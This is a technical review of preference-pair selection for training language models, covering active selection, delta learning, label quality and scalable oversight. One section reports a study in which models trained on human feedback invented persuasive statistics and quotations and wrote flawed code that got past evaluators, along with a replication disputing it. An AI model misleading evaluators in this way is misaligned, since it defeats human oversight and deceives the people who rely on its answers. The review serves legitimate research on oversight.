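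Accuracy on actively chosen pairs is misleading because it depends on how hard those pairs are to judge. Meta's Llama 2 reward model did well on pairs with a clear winner but was barely better than guessing on the closest ones. The same model would look good if a rule selected only the clear pairs, and nearly useless if it selected only the closest. If two developers each test on the pairs their own method picked, the difference between their results may come entirely from the pairs. Verhavert and colleagues had a similar problem when they wanted to check whether their examiners had become tired. They could no longer compare the usual error statistics, because adaptive pairing had given examiners pairs of different difficulty.

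A developer could try to correct for selection by giving more weight to pairs that the rule was unlikely to choose. This works only if every pair had a known, nonzero chance of selection, but a greedy rule gives most pairs no chance.

Setting aside some pairs before selection starts is safer. The developer would draw prompts and answers at random from what the current policy produces, have people label them, and keep them out of both training and pair selection. With 1,000 labels, 0.4% of the size of Meta's last Llama 2 batch, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Distinguishing two similar selection methods would take more labels, preferably from several people per pair so that noise in single labels doesn't hide the difference.

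The developer can use the same pairs to check for stretching by measuring how often the predicted winner wins. If training had stretched the gaps threefold, as adaptive pairing did with the essays, then in pairs with a predicted win rate of 95%, the predicted winner would win about 73% of the time. A hundred such pairs would be enough to see the difference.

A random test set includes few of the rare prompts where a bad answer could do serious harm, so those need a separate test. The set also goes out of date as the policy changes. The reward models for Meta's character chats lost much of their accuracy from one batch of labels to the next, and a test set of answers from an older policy might not show such a drop.

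## Near-ties, wide gaps and random pairs in training experiments

A developer choosing pairs to label can simply take near-ties, wide-gap pairs or random pairs. Near-ties have the best support in theory and in simulations where every item has its own score. Since 2025, however, several teams have trained language models on pairs chosen in different ways and compared the results. Wide-gap pairs have often produced better policies than near-ties, and in some experiments random pairs have done as well as any other method tested.

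### Near-ties and the size of a training step

The usual argument for near-ties is that a label is most informative when the choice is hardest to predict. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) adds that DPO learns little from a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin, because the resulting step is small. Each step is proportional to the probability that the policy gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.5 if it implied equal rewards for the two answers and about 0.05 if it already put the chosen one 3 points ahead.

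The paper's second argument is that the entropy of the predicted choice also peaks at a gap of 0. But the two arguments conflict when the policy ranks a pair wrongly. If the chosen answer is 3 points behind, the DPO step is nearly twice as large as at a tie, while the entropy is only 0.28 bits, the same as when the chosen answer is 3 points ahead. A developer can't tell these two cases apart before buying the label.

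Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos call random pairing the de facto standard and conclude from their simulations that developers should reconsider it. But their evidence comes from ranking a fixed set of items. In tests on language models' answers by Shen and colleagues and by Du and colleagues, near-tie selection did worse than D-optimal selection.

### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by training on pairs of answers that are both worse than its own. Imitating the better answer in each pair would make the model worse. But DPO trains it to prefer the better answer to the other, so it can learn from the difference between them, which the researchers call the delta.

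In a toy experiment that shows the effect, the team counted the bold headings in a small Llama model's answers, then trained the model in several ways on answers with two or three headings.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

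After learning to prefer three headings to two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading, although it had never seen an answer with more than three. The pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect. The experiment also shows a risk in using wide-gap pairs, because DPO could exaggerate an accidental difference between the answers, such as length, in the same way.

Geng and colleagues then tried to match Tülu 3, an openly documented model with eight billion parameters. Its developers had collected answers from much larger models and used GPT-4o to judge them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng's team started from Tülu 3 as it was before preference training and used the same prompts, but took every preferred answer from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The team assumed that the larger model's answer was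 better, so nobody judged the answers. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data.

GPT-4o agreed with the assumption about size on 80.5% of the pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead of the assumed ones gave an average score of 62.9, so correcting the apparent errors brought no overall benefit. A wide average gap seems to make training fairly tolerant of wrong labels on individual pairs.

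The team also compared all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, using GPT-4o to score answers from 1 to 5. The trained policy improved as the average score gap grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. That figure is a dataset average on GPT-4o's scale, so it can't serve as a target for the reward gap of a single pair. Two pairings made the policy worse than it was before training. Both used the 72-billion-parameter model's answers as preferred and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model's answers as rejected. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers were so much better than the policy's own that DPO trained it to avoid good behavior.

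They prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier, which they call the student. It learns to prefer the labels of one weak teacher to those of an even weaker one. A model's quality is its cosine similarity to the correct classifier, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. With qualities of 0.8 for the student and 0.5 and 0.3 for the teachers, the useful signal is

(0.5 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.072

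Training helps if this exceeds 0.8 times the overlap between the student's errors and the difference between the teachers' errors, so the overlap has to be below 0.09. In a model with many parameters, the overlap is usually close to zero if the errors are unrelated. But language models often learn from similar text and may share misconceptions. If the stronger teacher shares a student's misconception and the weaker one doesn't, preferring the stronger teacher could reinforce that misconception.

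### ActiveUltraFeedback and its nine selection rules

*ActiveUltraFeedback* uses the delta learning idea to choose which answers to label. For each prompt, 30 open models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each write an answer. Each model receives a random instruction to focus on helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty. The ensemble of small reward heads described earlier gives every answer an estimated score and a plausible range around it. A selection rule then picks two of the 30 answers, an AI judge labels them, and the ensemble trains on the new label before the next batch.

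The following four answers illustrate how the rules differ.

| Answer | Estimated score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| B | 1 | −1 to 3 |
| C | −2 | −2.5 to −1.5 |
| D | 0 | −2 to 2 |

The project's two new rules are both designed to pick pairs with wide gaps. DeltaUCB picks the pair whose gap could be largest, which here is B and C, because B could score as high as 3 and C as low as −2.5. DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) draws a random score for each answer from its range and picks the answer with the highest, then draws again and picks the answer with the lowest. Here it would pick A and C about 70% of the time and occasionally include an answer whose score is less certain.

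The team also tested three rules from research on dueling bandits. InfoMax picks the pair whose choice rate is most uncertain, here B and D. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws scores as DRTS does but takes the highest-scoring answer both times, so it would usually compare A with B. MaxMinLCB picks the answer with the best worst case against any rival and pairs it with the rival that gives that worst case, which is again A against B.

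The team used each rule to build a dataset from about 60,000 prompts. It then trained a policy with DPO and a separate reward model on each dataset, always starting from the same eight-billion-parameter model. The policy column gives the average percentage-point improvement on tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality. The last column gives the percentage-point improvement on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

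| Rule | Answers it compares | Answers judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random answers and one of the others | 4 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain choice | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
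| DTS | Two probably strong answers | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | Strong answer and its closest rival | 2 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | Probably strong and probably weak answer | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest possible gap | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

The team considers a difference significant if it is at least 0.8 points for policies or 2 points for reward models. Policies trained on pairs selected by any of the four wide-gap rules were much better than those trained on random pairs, while policies trained on pairs from the three bandit rules were worse. DTS and MaxMinLCB found good answers, as their designers intended, but compared them with other good answers.

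DeltaQwen produced the best policies, and it needed no labels because it applies Geng's assumption about model size. But its reward models were by far the worst, probably because they were trained on answers from only two models. Its policies' lead came from AlpacaEval 2, the test of general answer quality, in which an AI judge compares answers. On the other three tests, DRTS improved policies by an average of 8.3 points and DeltaQwen by 7.7. AlpacaEval 2 also accounts for more than half of DRTS's lead over random selection.

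The project reports that policies did as well or better with as little as one-sixth of the labeled data. Training them on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than training them on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule or by the bandit rules. Active selection reduced the labels needed for reward models by only a third, with about 40,000 labels matching the full dataset without active selection. In both cases the developer still has to generate 30 answers per prompt, so needing fewer labels helps most when labels cost much more than computation.

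The advantage over random selection also depended on how the team trained the policy. With IPO and SimPO, two variants of DPO, random pairs did much better than with DPO, but only when there were many of them. DRTS and DeltaUCB were still among the best and reached their top scores with less data, but DeltaQwen did much worse than with DPO.

### Prompts whose answers vary

A developer can also look for wide gaps when choosing prompts. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) generate five answers to each prompt and use a reward model to predict the choice rate for every pair. A prompt's preference variance is the average squared distance of these rates from 50%. It is 0 if all five answers are equally good and can't exceed 0.25.

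Selecting prompts by preference variance differs from selecting them by their largest single gap. Suppose one prompt gets four equally good answers and one terrible one, while another gets two good answers and three terrible ones. The largest gap is the same for both, but four of the first prompt's ten pairs have an obvious winner, compared with six of the second's, so their preference variances are about 0.10 and 0.15.

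The team proves that DPO's update on a prompt can't exceed a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. A prompt whose answers are all about equally good therefore can't change the policy much. High variance allows a large update but doesn't guarantee one.

On the version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for answer length, policies trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance scored 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than policies trained on a random half. In all six comparisons, they also scored higher than policies trained on the prompts with the largest single gap, by 0.4 to 2.1 points.

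The most striking result came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2, while training on the whole dataset peaked at 36.5%. The corrected win rates were 34.3% and 32.5%. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, so there is stronger evidence that the 10% did about as well as the whole dataset than that it did better. The experiment did not test a random 10%, which might have done as well if the dataset contains far more pairs than the model needed.

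An AI judge produced the labels in this experiment, as the description of the UltraFeedback method in *ActiveUltraFeedback* shows, though Guo and colleagues call them human annotations. The result is therefore weak evidence about how many human labels a developer could save.

### Pairs that are too difficult to learn from

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that some labeled pairs make a policy worse. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured its loss on the half it hadn't seen. They did this three times with different splits and called a pair difficult if its average loss was high. Difficulty was stable, in that four models learned to rank 300 test pairs correctly in much the same order across 40 training runs on different samples of the data.

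The team then trained policies on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for a Mistral model and from 15.5% to 25.3% for a Llama model. After correcting for answer length, the gains were smaller, from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama. Presenting the easy pairs in order of difficulty made little difference, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones.

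Difficult pairs in this sense include more than near-ties. A tie has a loss of 0.69, and a higher loss means the model favored the answer the label rejected. The discarded half therefore included both near-ties and pairs whose labels contradicted what the model had learned from the rest of the data.

To test whether wrong labels were the cause, the team reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, but the test is weak because reversing the labels of a whole group also spoils the correct ones. A better test reversed only the labels that contradicted a strong reward model's scores, and it raised the Mistral model's win rate by just 0.6 points. Gao and colleagues conclude that difficult pairs mostly exceed what the model can learn. In support, they found that the best share of the data to keep rose from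 64% for a three-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one, so there might be little reason to discard any pairs when training a much larger model.

The method saves no labeling, because it needs the label to calculate the loss. The approach in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also saves no labeling. It keeps pairs where separate judgments of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness favor the same answer. These judgments conflict in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs, and training on the 30% of data with the most agreement beat training on all of it.

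Developers can use more than one kind of pair. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) train reward models first on wide-gap pairs, which they create by instructing the model to write one good answer and one bad one. They then train on pairs that match an ordinary answer with a deliberately good or bad one, and finish with random pairs from a single model, which are often close in quality. Only the random pairs, a quarter of the total, need a judge.

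They then used the reward models to train policies. With a small Gemma model, the policies beat the starting model 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the task. Random pairs alone gave 80% to 86%, and pairs of deliberately good and bad answers alone gave 77% to 87%. Random pairs sorted from wide to narrow gaps gave 82% to 90%, depending on the task and how the team measured the gaps. Order therefore seems to matter when training reward models, even though Gao and colleagues found that it had little effect with DPO.

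### When random selection wins

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection during online DPO, where the current policy keeps generating new answers for labeling. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labels came from three reward models of different quality and three versions of GPT-5. The judge that supplied the labels also measured how often the trained policy beat its starting point.

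Their active method first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain about what to write. Among the answers to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest gap in the rewards implied by the policy. It is therefore a wide-gap rule, and the experiment doesn't test near-tie selection or D-optimal designs.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, policy and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows some of the largest differences, along with the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. Each figure is an average over three runs.

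| Policy, judge and task | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmarks, random | Benchmarks, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5, instructions | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini, harmlessness | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Gemma-2B, Beaver, harmlessness | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2B, DeBERTa, harmlessness | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemma-2B, Skywork, instructions | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.6 | −9.4 |
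| Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa, instructions | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

The active method's clearest benefit was that Gemma-2B collapsed, or suddenly lost general ability, less often on the harmlessness task. One bad run can dominate an average of three. Under the Beaver judge, for example, the average loss was 9.6 points, but results varied so much between runs that one may have lost about 28 points and the other two almost nothing. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilize fragile models. But the last two rows show that it didn't prevent collapses on general instructions, where Llama-3.2-3B collapsed only under the active method.

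Collapses can also raise the win rate. In one Gemma-2B run, the average answer fell from 206 characters to zero, and all 16 sampled answers were empty. The Beaver reward model still scored the trained policy higher than its starting point more than 70% of the time, so the win rate alone would not have revealed the collapse.

Each round of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active method and 9 seconds with random selection. The extra time is hard to justify when an AI judge supplies cheap labels. If people supplied the labels, three minutes of computing would be minor next to the time needed to read and compare a batch of answers, but the method would still have to produce better policies than random selection to be worth using.

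### Two results in favor of active selection

In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that a different active method did beat random selection. ActiveDPO measures the difference between two answers by comparing how each would change the policy's parameters during training. It then picks the pair whose difference is least like those already labeled. This is close to a greedy D-optimal design that ignores choice rates, but the features come from the policy itself. Because a language model has billions of parameters, the method compresses each difference to 8,192 numbers. It also scales the differences to the same magnitude, since shorter answers would otherwise get higher scores.

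In each round, the team generated three answers to each of 1,000 prompts and selected 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. They tested three models with two to seven billion parameters on summarizing Reddit posts and answering questions. ActiveDPO generally produced policies with higher average rewards than random selection and two other active methods. One of those methods, which Oh's team later adapted, did well with Gemma but worse than random selection with Llama 2.

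Lin and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for that method's uneven record. Early in training, the implied rewards are poor, so some answers predicted to win by a wide gap actually lose, and the labels correct those errors. Later, most of the wide gaps are real, and the labels only confirm what the policy has already learned. They also warn that selection methods tend to perform alike on very noisy data and on larger models. A reward model supplied all the labels and also scored the final policies on only 100 prompts per task.

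Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a much larger saving in labels. In experiments with Google's Gemma models, their algorithm used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training on 200,000. They extrapolate that one million labels could match ordinary training on a billion. The algorithm uses uncertainty about the reward to decide what to explore, but it also updates the policy as labels arrive and adds a small positive nudge to each training signal. Ordinary training used a fixed set of labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from choosing better pairs.

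### Why the results differ

One reason is that what makes labels useful for training a policy differs from what makes them useful for training a reward model. At the start of DPO, the policy implies a gap of zero for every pair, so each label pushes it equally hard towards the chosen answer. If the true gap is 0.2, about 55 out of 100 labels push towards the better answer and 45 push away from it, a net push of 10. If the true gap is 3, about 95 push towards it and 5 push away, a net push of 90. If the answers differ by similar amounts in other ways, wide-gap pairs initially move the policy about nine times as far in the right direction.

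A reward model has to estimate the size of the gaps between answers and score many kinds of answer, so it benefits more from variety and uncertain choices than a policy does. This fits the ActiveUltraFeedback results, where InfoMax did slightly better than random selection for reward models but was among the worst rules for policies. DeltaQwen showed the opposite pattern. The D-optimal results of Shen and colleagues were for reward models, while *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* judged its design by the trained policy, so the two studies tested different things.

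The experiments also measure the gap in different ways. ActiveUltraFeedback uses a separate ensemble, which can detect a wide gap that the policy hasn't learned yet. Oh's active method uses the policy's own implied rewards. These are all zero at first, so they can't rank the pairs. Later, the gap is widest between answers the policy already treats very differently, and if the label for such a pair matches the policy's ranking, DPO learns little from it.

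This may also explain why one 2025 paper recommends small gaps and another recommends easy pairs, although both use rewards implied by DPO. The gradient argument for small gaps concerns the policy during training, whereas Gao and colleagues calculate the loss with other models already trained on half the data. A pair can satisfy both rules if it is easy for those models and the policy hasn't learned it yet. No experiment here selected pairs this way, but it would be reasonable to test.

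The pool of answers matters too. ActiveUltraFeedback could compare an answer from a model with hundreds of billions of parameters with one from a model a thousandth of the size. Oh's team chose among answers from a single small policy, where the gaps are probably much narrower and any selection rule has less variation to choose from. A developer in that position may gain more by generating some answers with a weaker model than by searching harder among similar ones. But answers from other models may teach the policy less about its own mistakes.

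Oh and colleagues think strong pretraining leaves little for selection to improve. Their largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, beat its starting point only 53% to 58% of the time after training on random pairs, so even a perfect selection rule might not have improved it much. With the active method, it won 49% to 52% of the time, which is no clear improvement. None of these experiments trained a policy near the size of today's leading models, where selection could help more or less. Stronger models may need less preference training, but the results of Gao and colleagues suggest they can learn from pairs that are too difficult for smaller ones.

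The six main training studies, by Geng, Guo, Gao, Oh, Lin and Verma, and the ActiveUltraFeedback team, used AI judges instead of people. Geng's cheapest method needed no judge for its labels, but the team used one to measure the quality gaps between answers. Lin and Verma's ActiveDPO came closest to human labeling, because its reward models were trained on people's choices.

Using an AI judge instead of people could change which rule for choosing pairs looks best. ActiveUltraFeedback's judge scores each answer separately, using the probabilities it assigns to the scores from 1 to 5, so it can separate two close answers by a fraction of a point and would give the same label on a second run. A person comparing the same answers might choose almost at random. But consistent labels can still be wrong. In the *Curriculum-RLAIF* tests, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labeled pairs less accurately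 when the original human labelers had been less confident. A developer who switches from an AI judge to people may therefore replace consistent errors on close pairs with random ones.

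## When answers are better than the labeler can judge

The Bradley-Terry model treats an even split between labelers as equal quality, including when one answer is better but the labelers can't tell which. Better AI models produce more pairs like this, especially in long proofs, large programs and specialist advice. The usual rules for selecting pairs handle them badly.

Suppose a reward model for mathematical proofs has a feature for rigor, and careful readers with plenty of time would give that feature a weight of 2. If one proof in a pair is one unit more rigorous, these readers would pick it 88% of the time. The developer's labelers have ten minutes per pair, so they miss the gaps in the weaker proofs and pick each proof half the time.

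A rule that selects near-ties keeps picking these pairs. A D-optimal design switches to other pairs sooner, but its estimate is wrong. After 100 labels, the calculated information about the weight on rigor is 25, which gives a standard error of 0.2. The estimate is near 0, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.4 and excludes the true value of 2. The developer concludes that people don't care about rigor, and the policy isn't rewarded for it.

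To look for this mistake, a developer could give a sample of the pairs to people with more time, better tools or more expertise, since more labels of the same kind can't reveal it. These people will also split evenly if the two answers are equally good, but if one has a hidden flaw, they should choose the other more often. The developer could also give labelers separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't tell", which Meta combined for Llama 2, but that helps only if labelers notice when a pair is too hard for them.

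### What a label on a hard pair is worth

Suppose one of two answers is better, and each is equally likely to be the better one before anyone labels the pair. If a labeler picks the better answer with probability s, the label gives 1 − h(s) bits about which answer is better, where h is the entropy from the formula for information gain. A label that is right 80% of the time gives 0.28 bits, and one that is right 55% of the time gives 0.007. A developer would need at least 39 of the 55% labels to learn as much as from one 80% label. The table also shows how often a majority vote picks the better answer if labelers err independently.

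| Labels that are right | Bits per label | Majority of 7 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.71 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 0.28 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 65% | 0.07 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 55% | 0.007 | 61% | 84% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 0.007 | 39% | 16% |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3% | under 0.1% |

In the bottom two rows, labels are wrong more often than chance. A developer who knew this could reverse them, so they contain as much information as labels that are right as often as these are wrong. Otherwise, the developer will trust the majority, and each additional label will make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

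An accuracy of 55% can also hide large differences between people. If one labeler in ten can spot the flaw and the other nine guess, 55% of the labels are right. If the developer knows who can spot it, each of that person's labels carries one bit, and the average information per label across all ten rises from 0.007 to 0.1 bits. Choosing the labeler as well as the pair can therefore matter much more on hard pairs than on easy ones.

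### When persuasive answers mislead people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human preferences can make a model's mistakes harder to catch, by comparing people's judgments of small models' answers before and after reinforcement learning. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

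| Task | Judgments that were wrong, before | After | Wrong answers that people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but evaluators accepted their answers more often. In one of the three settings, evaluators did worse overall than chance. When a trained model was wrong about a passage, evaluators believed it about two-thirds of the time, so a larger panel would usually have been more confident in the wrong answer.

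The trained reading models invented convincing statistics and quotations. They also argued consistently, whereas an untrained model might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other. The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read and passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. In the reading task, they also marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence, so keeping only the labels that people felt sure about would not have removed those errors.

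There is good reason to doubt that ordinary training has this effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the original study's code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before it was given to the model. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to determine the answer. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. In the replication, the trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The code also truncated roughly a third of the programming prompts.

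Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Wen's team told them it had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often have limited information too.

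The human judgments are still evidence that people can do worse than chance when judging persuasive wrong answers, but they don't show how often normal training produces such answers. The evaluators also judged one answer at a time, and a labeler who sees a sound answer next to a flawed one might notice the flaw more easily.

The replication also shows that when the judge can't tell which answer is right, training can improve the arguments without improving the answers. A reward model that has never seen the passage can reward an argument only for how good it sounds. Chandna and colleagues gave the passage back to both the policy and the reward model at once, so their test doesn't show how much each change contributed.

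### Labeling only the pairs people can judge

A developer can avoid bad labels by collecting them only for pairs that labelers can judge, and hope that what the model learns also applies to harder pairs. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes two lines of research on this idea. Easy-to-hard generalization trains an evaluator on easier problems and uses it to supervise a model on harder ones. Weak-to-strong generalization trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels and tests whether the strong model can outperform the weaker one, which might happen because the labels bring out knowledge the strong model already has.

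Easy-to-hard generalization works when the same features matter in easy and hard pairs. For example, labelers may be able to spot a missing case in a half-page proof. If the reward model represents a missing case in a ten-page proof the same way, the weight it learned from the short proof applies there too. But labels on short proofs give no information about failures that only long proofs can have.

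Experimental design offers a partial check on whether labels on easy pairs can teach a reward model to compare answers in hard pairs. A developer can restrict the candidates to pairs that labelers can judge, and choose among them to minimize the variance of the predicted reward gaps on the hard pairs. This is a G-optimal design whose candidates and targets are different pairs. If the variance stays high, the easy pairs don't contain the relevant features. Low variance doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because the calculation can't account for features that the reward model doesn't represent.

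Weak-to-strong generalization depends on the kind of errors the weak supervisor makes. Suppose 65% of its labels are right. If the errors are random, then out of 1,000 similar pairs, about 650 labels push the student towards the better answer and 350 push it away, and a student that learns the overall pattern can be right far more than 65% of the time. If the supervisor instead always picks the longer answer, and that answer is better in 65% of pairs, its accuracy is the same, but the easiest pattern for the student to learn is to prefer longer answers.

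Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested how a small model's confidence in its labels affects larger models trained on them. They trained the small model on people's labels for 30% of the pairs in Anthropic's data and had it label the rest. They measured its confidence in each label by the difference between its scores for the two answers. They then trained the larger models with DPO on different shares of those labels, starting with the most confident. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the one it gave before DPO, averaged over harmlessness data, helpfulness data and both combined.

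| Labels used | OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Weak model, most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Weak model, most confident 75% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| Weak model, all | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Human, all | 65.7% | 60.4% |

The small models agreed with people on only 63% to 69% of the pairs, yet policies trained on their most confident 30% of labels were better than policies trained on human labels for all of the pairs. The gain may have come from choosing clear pairs, as it seems to in delta learning and other training experiments, rather than from the small models judging better than people. Afzali and colleagues did not test this by training a policy on human labels for the same 30%. Each result also comes from a single run, and the baselines may have differed because each policy started from a model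 that had already learned to imitate the answers its own set of labels preferred.

Weighting each pair worked better than using a cutoff. The weight was 2 × (P − 0.5), where P is the small model's predicted probability for its own choice, so a tie gets a weight of 0 and a 95% prediction gets 0.9. Averaged over both model families, weighting scored 72.3%, compared with 68.5% for keeping only the top 30% of pairs.

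The advantage of weighted labels shrank as the student model grew. On the combined Anthropic data, they beat human labels by 73.3% to 66.0% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only 80.6% to 78.8% for a 14-billion-parameter one. This is a concern because developers need this kind of generalization most when the model is much more capable than its supervisor. People could also judge the answers in this data, so the study didn't test what happens when they can't.

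The method could still help choose pairs, because a small model can calculate its confidence before anyone pays for a label. A developer could use that confidence to find pairs that people are likely to judge correctly, which is almost the opposite of looking for near-ties. The developer would have to check the confidence against people's actual accuracy, since a small model can be confident for a bad reason, such as an answer's length.

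### Helping people judge harder pairs

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. An AI can critique an answer by pointing out possible flaws. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Task decomposition splits a long problem into parts that people can check separately. Such help can be worthwhile even when it is slow. If each comparison takes six times as long but accuracy rises from 55% to 80%, the developer gets more than six times as much information per hour.

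The help has to let people catch the AI's mistakes, though. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and the labeler always accepts its answer. The labels are then also right 75% of the time, but they contain nothing the developer couldn't have obtained from the AI alone.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. In their first study, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions on which the AI, a version of GPT-4, was 75% accurate. Everyone could discuss the questions with the AI, and half first read its arguments for both answers. These arguments did not improve people's accuracy overall, but they made people more accurate when the AI was wrong.

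The overall result doesn't show a benefit that matters for labeling. Because the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, a three-point loss on those questions would cancel a nine-point improvement on the rest. But a label is most useful when it corrects the AI, so a developer might show arguments for both sides mainly on pairs where the AI judge is likely to be wrong, if the developer can predict which pairs those are.

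In the second study, people checked the AI's long answers by searching online, and half of these people also received the AI's advice on how to do the research. The advice didn't help overall. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. So labelers who look things up may still trust a wrong answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a more optimistic study from 2022, in which people and a language model did better together than either did alone. They found that the benefit probably came partly from people knowing things the model didn't. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. A person could have done well by answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model otherwise, but that strategy becomes less useful as models learn more. They also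 cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that when the AI was better than the people, teams of both usually did worse than the AI alone.

Yin and colleagues propose asking experts only about what they know. Suppose a medical question has four possible diagnoses, each in a different specialty. A cardiologist may be unable to name the disease but sure that it isn't a heart condition. The method picks one specialist at random and asks whether the diagnosis in their field is the right one. Each "no" rules out an option, and with K options the developer can estimate an AI's accuracy as

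accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

where q is the share of these questions on which the AI avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. When the AI is wrong, its answer matches a randomly chosen wrong option only one time in K − 1, so with four options each match represents three errors. If the AI avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

These labels are less informative than ordinary ones, so a developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy times as many for the same precision. That is 3.9 times as many in this example and 12.4 times as many with ten options. Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to score candidates in an automatic search for better AI agents, which improved the agents' performance.

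The formula is valid only if the specialist is chosen at random. If each question went to the specialist for the AI's own answer, the formula would be invalid but also unnecessary, because that specialist could say directly whether the AI was right. With random assignment, though, the same labels can be used to test other models later.

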